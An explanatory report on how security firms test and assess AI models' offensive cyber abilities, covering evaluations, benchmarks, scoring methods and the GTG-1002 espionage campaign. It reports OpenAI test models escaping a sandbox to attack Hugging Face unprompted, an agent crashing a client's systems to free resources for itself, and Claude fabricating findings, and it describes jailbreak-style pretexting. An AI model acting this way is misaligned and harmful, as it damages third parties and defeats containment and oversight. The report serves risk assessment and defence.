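# How security firms that work with AI developers assess and describe the risk of AI-driven breaches

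## What do security firms do for AI developers?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, hire cybersecurity firms to test how well a new model can hack before its release and to help investigate when a model gets into a real system. Some firms receive models that the public cannot use, so that they can look for weaknesses in their customers' software. Many also comment publicly on how dangerous the models are and sell products to protect against that danger. These relationships drew wide attention in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed hacking incidents that arose during security tests of their models.

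CrowdStrike, an American firm whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of intrusion, has held most of these roles for one developer, OpenAI. In April 2026 it announced in *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) that OpenAI had selected it for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI confirmed this the same day in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI (2026) named CrowdStrike among the outside advisers it had worked with since early in its response. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a product to monitor and restrain OpenAI's Codex agents on customers' systems. By the end of that month, according to CrowdStrike, some of OpenAI's business customers could buy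 Falcon with money they had already committed to OpenAI.

This means that anyone who sees CrowdStrike's name beside a statement about AI hacking needs to know in what capacity the firm is speaking. None of this is secret, and it doesn't show that the firm's advice was biased.

### Testing with the safeguards off

An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by running commands and using tools, without a person directing each step. A developer or its contractor runs a cyber evaluation to test how well the agent finds and exploits security weaknesses. During the test, the agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems.

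A sandbox may still need a limited connection to outside systems. In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server that fetched copies from public registries. OpenAI reported that the models got out by exploiting a zero-day in that server, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the people who could have fixed it.

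Released models have safeguards, which include trained refusals and filters that stop them from helping with attacks. For this test, OpenAI reduced the refusals and left out the filters because it wanted to estimate the models' maximal ability. This practice is common. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described developers switching safeguards off in tests that the firm Irregular ran for them. With safeguards on, a model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task even if it could have written one, so the test measures a mix of willingness and ability. Developers want to measure ability separately because an attacker who gets around the refusals can make full use of it.

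OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between what a model can do and what it will do, though that was not its purpose. Asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, a common web technology, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined or offered a harmless substitute such as a version scanner. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, the trusted-access version also declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to be more permissive. The three versions responded differently despite having much the same ability, so a tester who saw only the ordinary version's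 response would have badly underestimated that ability.

The drawback of testing this way is that the model runs at its most capable with the fewest restraints, so containing it depends heavily on the sandbox.

### Testing before release

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is the firm that features most in this report. It is an Israeli company with offices in Israel and the United States. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in November 2023, according to Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*. Lahav, the chief executive, had been an AI researcher at IBM, where he worked on a system that could argue with people. Nevo, the chief technology officer, spent twelve years in Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence, then sold a startup and set up a team at Google that detects wildfires from satellite images.

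Irregular (2025) became publicly known in September 2025, when it announced that it had raised $80 million over two rounds, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported that Sequoia put $30 million into the first round. The second, of about $50 million, followed within weeks, with money from Redpoint, Swish Ventures and several individuals, including Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud-security company Wiz. Irregular then had 25 employees. A year later it had 50, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round, not yet final, at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

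Irregular runs simulated attacks to test AI models for their developers. It checks whether a model can evade antivirus software, map an unfamiliar computer system or carry out an offensive operation by itself, and how well the model withstands attacks. Its testing system connects to the developers' development pipelines, so testing can begin long before a model is finished. Ynetnews put Irregular's revenue in late 2025 at millions of dollars a year, most of it from developers that pay for this work, such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and some from governments, including the UK and the European Union.

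Developers publish some of the results in system cards, which report a model's test results and safety measures. Irregular says in a press release that OpenAI cited the firm's evaluations in the cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Anthropic used SOLVE, the firm's framework for scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks, to vet the cyber risks of Claude 4. Irregular also lists a paper by Google DeepMind researchers that cites the firm, a white paper written with Anthropic on protecting model weights, and a study with the research institute RAND on the theft and misuse of models. Lahav was guarded when Ynetnews asked about GPT-5.1, citing "strong confidentiality agreements", so outsiders learn about a given test largely when the developer chooses to tell them.

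It is unclear when Google and OpenAI became Irregular's clients. Nevo said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that the two companies "have become our clients", suggesting that this was recent. But Irregular's press release had claimed OpenAI as a partner a year earlier, and Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired the firm. Nevo may have meant newer or larger contracts.

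Ynetnews put the potential market at about ten companies, perhaps fewer, so losing even one client would hurt a testing firm. Models from four developers reached the internet from tests that Irregular oversaw. Lahav blamed an error in setting up the isolation, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. Nevo nonetheless told Globes that no client had left and that relations had grown closer. That may be because Irregular handled the matter well, or because its clients have few alternatives.

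Irregular also does work other than testing. Nevo said that it now helps train developers' models to make them safer, which means it may later have to assess models it helped train. Lahav described work that was much more like investigating an accident than running a test. He told Ynetnews about an urgent trip to the United States after an agent crashed a client's internal systems. The client had given the agent a defensive task and too little computing power, and the agent had flooded other processes until they failed, apparently to free up resources for itself. The client's name is not public, and Lahav is the only source for the account.

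Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, does what Semafor calls adversarial testing of leading models before release. This usually means trying to make a model misbehave by feeding it hostile inputs. Developers need this testing to learn whether a model's safeguards work, and they also need cyber evaluations with the safeguards off to learn what the model can do without them.

### Investigation after a breach

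Incident response, the work of reconstructing, containing and repairing a breach, is a long-established and well-paid business for security firms. The organisation that calls in a firm normally pays it and receives its findings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to "validate our understanding of the actions the models took" inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's, and to check the effects on other companies. OpenAI's announcement did not give the financial terms. CrowdStrike was to check an account that OpenAI was putting together itself, which is a narrower job than investigating from scratch. Hugging Face's own security staff had detected the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it before OpenAI's team made contact.

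OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research a different task, which was to examine the models' behaviour during the incident. Both are non-profit research organisations, and neither sells security software. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that may not do as their developers intend. OpenAI said that the two would publish their findings and the scope and terms of their engagement.

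The two kinds of investigator need different skills. A forensic team uses logs to establish which machines an intruder reached, with which credentials, and what it took. Those facts don't explain why an agent trying to pass a test went after another company's database. OpenAI's early explanation was that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Checking that claim requires studying the agents' recorded reasoning and choices, and a firm known for tracking criminal gangs has no special advantage in that work. Although METR and Redwood are non-profits, they still depended on OpenAI, because they could examine only what it let them see.

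Governments also test advanced AI models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI gave both institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for defenders, to assess its abilities and safeguards. Taxpayers fund this work, and neither institute has a product to sell. Still, they aren't fully separate from the commercial testers. Irregular says the UK government uses its SOLVE framework, and Calcalist listed the UK government as an Irregular client.

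### Early access to restricted models

A developer that commissions a test pays the security firm. In an access programme for defenders, the developer instead supplies a model that it considers too dangerous for general release, often with free credits to run it, and the firm uses the model to protect its paying customers.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April it added more tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI said in May that approved users could analyse malware or test whether a fix worked, but that its filters still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. The first participants included large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike,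 Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits, and the first recipients included smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

Anthropic had opened its own programme, Project Glasswing, that same April. It gave eleven outside launch partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both developers' programmes, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

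By August, OpenAI had expanded a partner programme under the name Daybreak. *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that sixteen firms, from consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG to network companies such as Cloudflare, may use OpenAI's cyber models on behalf of their clients. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, while Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to show what a real intruder could reach. Clients receive the findings but cannot use the models themselves. Identity checks, logging and human oversight vary by engagement, so a client has to check its contract to see which apply.

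A decent argument for this design is that partners already know their customers' systems, and many organisations could not run such a model safely or usefully themselves. OpenAI's stated reason is that security vendors can turn a model's ability into protection, for example by blocking an attack at the network's edge before a repair is ready. The developer also learns how its models perform in real use and gains partners who help sell them. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said more bluntly in IDM's report that AI providers need customers to buy subscriptions and use their products.

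The partners now build products on OpenAI's models. *Daybreak Defense Network* lists more than a dozen, including a CrowdStrike tool that ranks risks in cloud systems and a Palo Alto Networks service that tests which of a client's weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Another, from a company named Abnormal, detects rogue AI in customers' cloud accounts.

### Public commentary

Security firms also comment publicly on AI, whether or not a developer commissions them. They talk to journalists, post on social media and publish reports, which brings them attention and sales. Access to restricted models has changed how much weight this commentary carries, because only people given access by a developer can speak about those models from experience.

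In a post quoted in AI Magazine's *GPT 5.4-Cyber & OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Programme*, Lee Klarich, the chief product and technology officer of Palo Alto Networks, called the newest models "a turning point for cybersecurity". He cited his firm's membership of both programmes and its early tests of Mythos Preview. He may well have been right, but most readers could not repeat the tests because the model was not on public release, and his company sells protection against the attacks that such models make possible.

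Security firms' commercial interests don't always lead them to raise alarm about AI models. *What Are Security Experts Saying About OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber?* (Alger, 2026) collected reactions from vendors, and several of them played down the model itself. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, which sells tools for checking software, stressed that finding bugs is very different from fixing them. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, which organises outside researchers to find flaws, said the bottleneck was verifying findings and coordinating researchers. Marcus Fowler of Darktrace concluded by recommending monitoring, which his firm sells. All three made reasonable points, but they also placed the main problem close to their own firms' products.

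### The parts of breach risk

Fowler also argued that analysing weak code faster does not automatically reduce risk, because organisations still have to write, test and install fixes, and because attackers also get in through stolen identities, setup errors and insiders. This argument does not depend on what Darktrace sells, and it implies that a model's skill at finding flaws is not the same as the risk of a breach.

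Breach risk has separate parts. Someone or something has to attempt an attack. The attempt has to succeed, which depends on the attacker's ability and on the target's defences. And a success does some amount of harm. Over a year, for one organisation, the parts multiply:

expected harm = number of attempts expected × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm of a success

Suppose a company expects ten serious attempts a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and a successful breach would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. If a new model doubles an attacker's chance of success and all ten attackers have it, the expected loss rises to $2 million. If safeguards and access controls keep the model from nine of them, the loss rises only to $1.1 million. If the company also uses a similar model to repair its systems and halves every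 attacker's chance of success, the loss falls to $550,000. If the new model instead leaves the chance of success at 2 per cent but makes attacks so cheap that attempts triple, the expected loss is $3 million.

A cyber evaluation bears directly on only one part of this calculation, the attacker's ability, which is one of the two factors that determine the chance of success. According to IDM, Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. This result measures ability against one fixed set of defences. It does not show how many criminals would have such a model, whether a given hospital or bank is better defended than the simulation, or what a breach there would cost. If a developer tests with the safeguards off, as it has good reason to do, the result also leaves out one of the barriers an attacker would face.

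Other firms hold most of the missing figures. CrowdStrike tracks more than 280 groups of attackers, and argued in its April announcement that data on real attacks shows which vulnerabilities matter most. Incident responders see which defences failed and what the failure cost. Irregular has access to unreleased models, but its tests don't give it a comparable view of the criminal market. CrowdStrike's records of past attackers are a weak guide to a model that none of them has used yet.

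The Hugging Face incident complicates the estimate of attempts in particular, because the attempt came from models working on a test, not from a criminal who picked the target. The expected number of attempts now depends partly on how often agents go outside their task unprompted, which a score for hacking skill does not measure.

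## How do they measure what a model can do as an attacker?

Testers measure an agent's hacking ability by giving it a target it is allowed to attack and recording how far it gets. The target can be one flawed program or a whole simulated company. The result depends on how strong the defences are, how much time the agent has and how success is defined, and changing any of these can affect the result more than changing the model.

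### Designing and running a test

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database, the live database the business runs on. Irregular chose this threat because its clients and its own analysts considered it an important real-world risk.

Its engineers then invented a name for the company, simulated its network and gave the agent the internal addresses where it should find its target. The agent had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys (secret files that work like passwords), learn how the surrounding systems were arranged, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular says that tests like this sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it. In this case the access was a mistake, and a handful of runs ended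 in attacks on a real organisation.

Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations, with different settings for different threats. It tests at least two models, the one awaiting release and a baseline, because a raw success rate is hard to interpret alone. If the new model completes a scenario in 40 per cent of runs and a model already on sale completes it in 38 per cent, releasing the new one gives attackers little they didn't already have. If the older model completes it in only 5 per cent, the release could add much more risk, which the developer would have to consider.

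Even thousands of runs can leave only a few for each combination of model, challenge and setting. For example, 3,000 runs split across two models, 50 challenges and three settings per challenge come to ten runs per combination. Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete the work, and a single run can go on for hundreds of turns, so nobody can read everything the agents did. Irregular considers manual review necessary but insufficient, and at this scale a tester also needs a success condition that software can check.

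### Capture-the-flag tasks and exploit benchmarks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, where the agent can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. The agent succeeds if it submits the flag. The format comes from human hacking contests. The tasks are easy to repeat, and the scores are hard to dispute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large set of them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's restricted model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

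Each task tests a skill in isolation, though, and the set is nearly too easy to show how much the best models can do. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert eight hours or more.

An exploit benchmark tests a narrower and usually harder skill, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg; 185 concern V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript; and 193 concern the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

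For each task, the agent gets the program, an input that triggers the flaw and a short description. It then has two hours to run code it isn't authorised to run, which it proves by fetching a flag. A second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the first used the intended flaw, because agents often find another way in. Wang and colleagues left the standard defences off for the main runs, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. The three best models did as follows.

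| Model | Flags captured, defences off | Successes through the intended flaw, defences off | Successes that survived with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

The headline figures of 157 and 120 are 17 and 13 per cent of the tasks. These figures are useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker doesn't care which flaw worked, so the flag counts are closer to what an attacker would gain, and the two leading models have nearly equal flag counts. The defences, which include randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory, made a much bigger difference than the choice between those two models. They stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's successful attacks and more than four fifths of GPT-5.5's.

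The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 isn't entirely like for like. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but the paper also has co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped to produce the Mythos Preview results. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only one AI judge, a Claude model, checked its successes, whereas two judges checked most of the others. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, the Claude judge made two mistakes, accepting two of the 28 attacks that had used the wrong flaw, or about 7 per cent. At that rate Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high, which would still leave most of its lead.

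Wang and colleagues ran the main tests through programmes that remove the developers' filters, and GPT-5.5 scored 120. When they put OpenAI's normal filters back on, every attempt failed, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools. The filters might still fail against a real attacker, because the researchers used their ordinary prompts and an attacker would try to disguise the request.

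### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can string many steps together. AISI's range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network where the attacker already has a foothold. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, figure out how unfamiliar software works and finally take data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. It describes the agent's setup as fairly standard, with a simple loop for reasoning and acting and Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools.

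In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The uncertainty is usually expressed as an exact 95 per cent interval, which for three successes in ten runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and a model with a rate of 65 per cent would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps widely with the first. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the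 same true success rate, nine successes in their twenty combined attempts would be split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time.

So the jump from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version never finished it and got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office IT. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early version, very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from a much stronger one that went to the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders. Epoch AI thinks some of the public disagreement about the model came from people testing different versions. Anyone quoting a result for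 "Mythos Preview" needs to know which version the tester used.

These intervals also reflect only chance variation between runs on the same simulated network. A thousand more runs would narrow them but wouldn't show how the model would do on a network with a different layout or better passwords.

Irregular builds its own tests of whole operations. Its *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, diagrams that show which steps an attacker must complete before others become possible. Irregular tests whole operations because a model may do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from its own errors. That is a good reason, but Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks "underestimate operational risk", which seems backwards. If a model can do the separate tasks but can't combine them, its scores on those tasks make it look more dangerous than it is.

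### Scoring the difficulty of a challenge

A success rate also depends on how hard the challenge is, and testers often label difficulty loosely, so one may call "hard" what another calls "medium". AISI measures difficulty by the hours a human expert would need. Irregular uses its own score, SOLVE, which it developed partly because paying people to attempt every challenge is expensive.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* breaks a challenge's difficulty into four components: how hard it is to analyse the code, find the vulnerability and develop the exploit, and how much expert knowledge the work requires. An evaluator who knows the solution answers narrower questions about each component, such as how much code there is, how many kinds of bug are involved and how many techniques the exploit needs. Each component gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines these into a total close to the score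 of the hardest component. A newcomer to security research could solve a challenge with a total below 4, while 4 to 6.9 calls for an experienced researcher, 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and 9 or more for top-level skill. Irregular uses ranges of this score to sort the challenges on its testing platform into five levels.

Irregular checked SOLVE against DownUnderCTF 2023, a contest that Australian university societies organised and 2,073 teams entered. Its staff scored 16 of the challenges and compared the scores with how many teams had solved each one. The scores accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in the number of teams that solved a challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and about 72 per cent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no contest, but 16 challenges from an event that also caters for beginners provide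 little evidence about the top of the scale, where the most worrying models now operate. Irregular also acknowledges that different experts may give different scores, and that a challenge may not be equally hard for a person and a model. SOLVE cannot rate the search for an undiscovered vulnerability, because the evaluator must know the flaw in advance.

The original score covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends it to whole operations by adding reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The evaluator first splits the operation into steps and scores five of the six capabilities in each step, leaving planning for the end. Then:

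step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here the c's are the five capability scores, e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a step might score 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for staying hidden and 0 for the other three. The first two scores contribute about 20.1 and 6.7, and each zero contributes 1, so the sum is 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose natural logarithm is about 3.2. The need for stealth raises the step's difficulty only from 3.0 to 3.2, because each extra point on the scale represents work roughly 2.7 times as hard.

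The evaluator scores the whole operation by combining the step scores in the same way and adding one fifth of the planning score. Irregular's published example is a ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, so every step would be within a newcomer's reach. Planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84, and the total of 5.4 puts the operation as a whole in the band for an experienced researcher.

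That may well be right, since completing ten connected steps is a skill in itself. But it follows from the formula, and the contest data can't confirm it because the contest's challenges were separate. When it first shared SOLVE+ with partners, Irregular warned that the single total may mislead and recommended looking instead at the capability scores, which show where a model fails. A model that stops at the one step that requires stealth poses a different problem from one that can't find the database.

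### Rating how far attackers rely on AI

All these instruments measure what a model can do in a test. The AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3), from the cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, instead measures how far actual attacks depend on AI. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* places examples on the scale's five levels.

| Level | What attackers do with AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and demonstrations | PromptLock, AI-powered ransomware that turned out to come from an academic paper |
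| 2. Adopting | Speed up familiar work, such as writing phishing emails or code | OSSTUN, a tool for controlling hacked machines that a state-sponsored group developed with Google's Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Make AI part of the attack, for example to generate commands as it runs | Lamehug, which obtains commands for exploring a victim's computer from a model hosted on Hugging Face |
| 4. Transforming | Run operations of many steps through agents, with a person still involved | A contested case: the espionage campaign using Claude Code that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 |
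| 5. Scaling | Run whole campaigns with no human oversight | None verified when Recorded Future published the scale |

The scale helps readers discount inflated claims, such as a headline about the "first AI ransomware" when the program is only at Level 1. But it is a muddled measure of autonomy, because the lower levels mostly reflect how seriously attackers have adopted AI, while the upper ones reflect how little a person has to do. For example, PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, is at Level 1 because it was experimental. That ranks it below a criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails.

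The Hugging Face incident also fits only part of the original definition of Level 5, the scale's highest level of autonomy. It matches the part about human oversight but not the part about who is attacking. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* put OpenAI's models at that level because they carried out an attack from start to finish by themselves. But the original definition describes attackers building systems to run campaigns at scale, while OpenAI's models were trying to solve ExploitGym and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

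### From a test result to a system card

The test results go to the developer, which decides what to do about the model and what to publish. An outside firm can supply a result for the system card, as Irregular did for GPT-5, or a way to measure the model, as it did when Anthropic used SOLVE to judge Claude 4. In both cases the developer writes the card. A government body such as AISI can publish its own findings, as it did for Mythos Preview, so readers get the tester's own account of the test's limits.

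Developers also set risk thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or tighter access. They usually write these in words, but tests produce numbers, so someone has to decide whether a score meets a threshold. Irregular designed SOLVE to help with this. The company wanted to be able to say that a model consistently solves challenges of one difficulty, struggles with a higher one and fails at one higher still. With SOLVE+, Irregular also treats the score as a measure of uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user. On this reading, a model that completes an expert-level step gives expert-level ability to whoever operates it.

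That holds only if the model completes the step reliably, or if the user can recognise a failure and try again. A model that succeeds one time in ten is less useful to a novice who can't tell a working exploit from a broken one than it is to an expert.

An easy test can help show that a model is below a threshold for attacks on well-defended companies. If the model can't take over an undefended network, even with its safeguards off and plenty of time, it probably can't take over a defended one. If it does succeed, the test doesn't show whether it could take over a defended network. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A developer in that position must either wait for a harder test or treat the threshold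 as crossed to be safe.

### From a score to the risk of a breach

An ordinary company cares about how likely an attack on its own network is to succeed, and a high test score overstates that likelihood for three reasons. AISI's range has no active defenders, and it lacks much of the defensive software that real companies use. The agent also isn't penalized for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network it may lose its access after a few noisy attempts.

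The range also starts after the break-in. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting a foothold in a company and a 30 per cent chance of finishing the attack from there, the whole attack has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding, without accounting for anything defenders do.

The safeguards are off too, which on ExploitGym made the difference between 120 successes and none.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* draws the same lesson about defenders and calls for tests that go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive targets. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows that monitoring tools alone don't make a test realistic, because alerts don't stop an intruder if nobody responds to them. Its two simulated networks, one of them a technology company's with about 20 machines, included such tools, but the attacking agent took over both when no defender opposed it.

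The same tests may also understate what a determined attacker could do. AISI let its agents use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and an attacker with a large budget could keep going. On ExploitGym, each agent had one attempt at each task and no specialised hacking tools. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept finding new exploits well past the two-hour mark. All the models together, including the longer runs, solved 239 tasks, while the best single model solved 157 in two hours. An attacker can also use several models. RAND saw one model build on the progress another had made in a target system, which saved time and money.

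Repeated attempts also help an attacker. A model that completes an attack 30 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83 per cent of the time. The interval for three successes in ten starts at a true rate of 7 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 30 per cent, while at the top of the interval it would be above 99 per cent. An attacker with many possible victims can also move on to the next one after a failure.

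Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the target. Where a company has staff watching its network and responding to alarms, repeated noisy attempts are more likely to be detected, and AISI's completion rates probably overstate a model's chances. For the many organisations with nobody watching, an undefended range is a fair imitation once an intruder is inside, and the scores may be too low because the tests limit tokens, time and tools. The real organisation that models attacked by mistake during Irregular's test was of this kind. It lacked several common security practices, and Irregular said that most leading models could easily exploit it.

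## Were the earlier claims of AI-run hacking accepted by security specialists?

Security specialists accepted the earlier claims only in part. They argued at length over two that Anthropic made before July 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Much of the criticism was about how Anthropic described the campaign and the model's abilities, and how little outsiders could check.

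Critics and defenders were often arguing about different points. A critic could accept that the hackers had broken in and still say that they used ordinary tools, or doubt that Claude had done 90 per cent of the work. For each claim, it helps to ask separately whether the event happened, how much the AI did on its own, and whether ordinary organisations were at greater risk afterwards.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

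Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

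The attackers had built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small jobs, handed them to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. It also connected Claude to hacking tools, nearly all of them open source, such as network scanners and password crackers. A job like checking whether a password works looks harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude they were testing defences for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic described the division of work as follows.

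| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost none | Picked the organisation and started the framework |
| Mapping the target | Catalogued systems and possible weaknesses, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it (1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
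| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of credentials and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched a database, created a hidden account and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

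### Did the campaign happen?

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the attacker's internet addresses or the digital fingerprints (hashes) of its files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, said that the report had none and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive security specialist known as djnn listed what such a report normally contains, including web domains, file hashes and the names of the attackers' tools, and said that Anthropic had left all of it out.

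A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published the kind of evidence that readers could reasonably expect from Anthropic. Volexity concluded that another group with suspected links to China was using language models, and it released indicators along with its reasoning. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of a model, and relied on a combination of clues, such as the campaign's tempo and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had much better evidence of model use, since it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, but it showed readers much less of that evidence.

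Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to share them with the general public. This partly answers Beaumont, because the partners could look for the attackers, but it doesn't help companies without an agreement or let independent researchers check Anthropic's account.

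Some specialists found the attribution to China odd. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a state group that wanted secrecy would probably build its own system, and suggested that the hackers wanted the world to notice.

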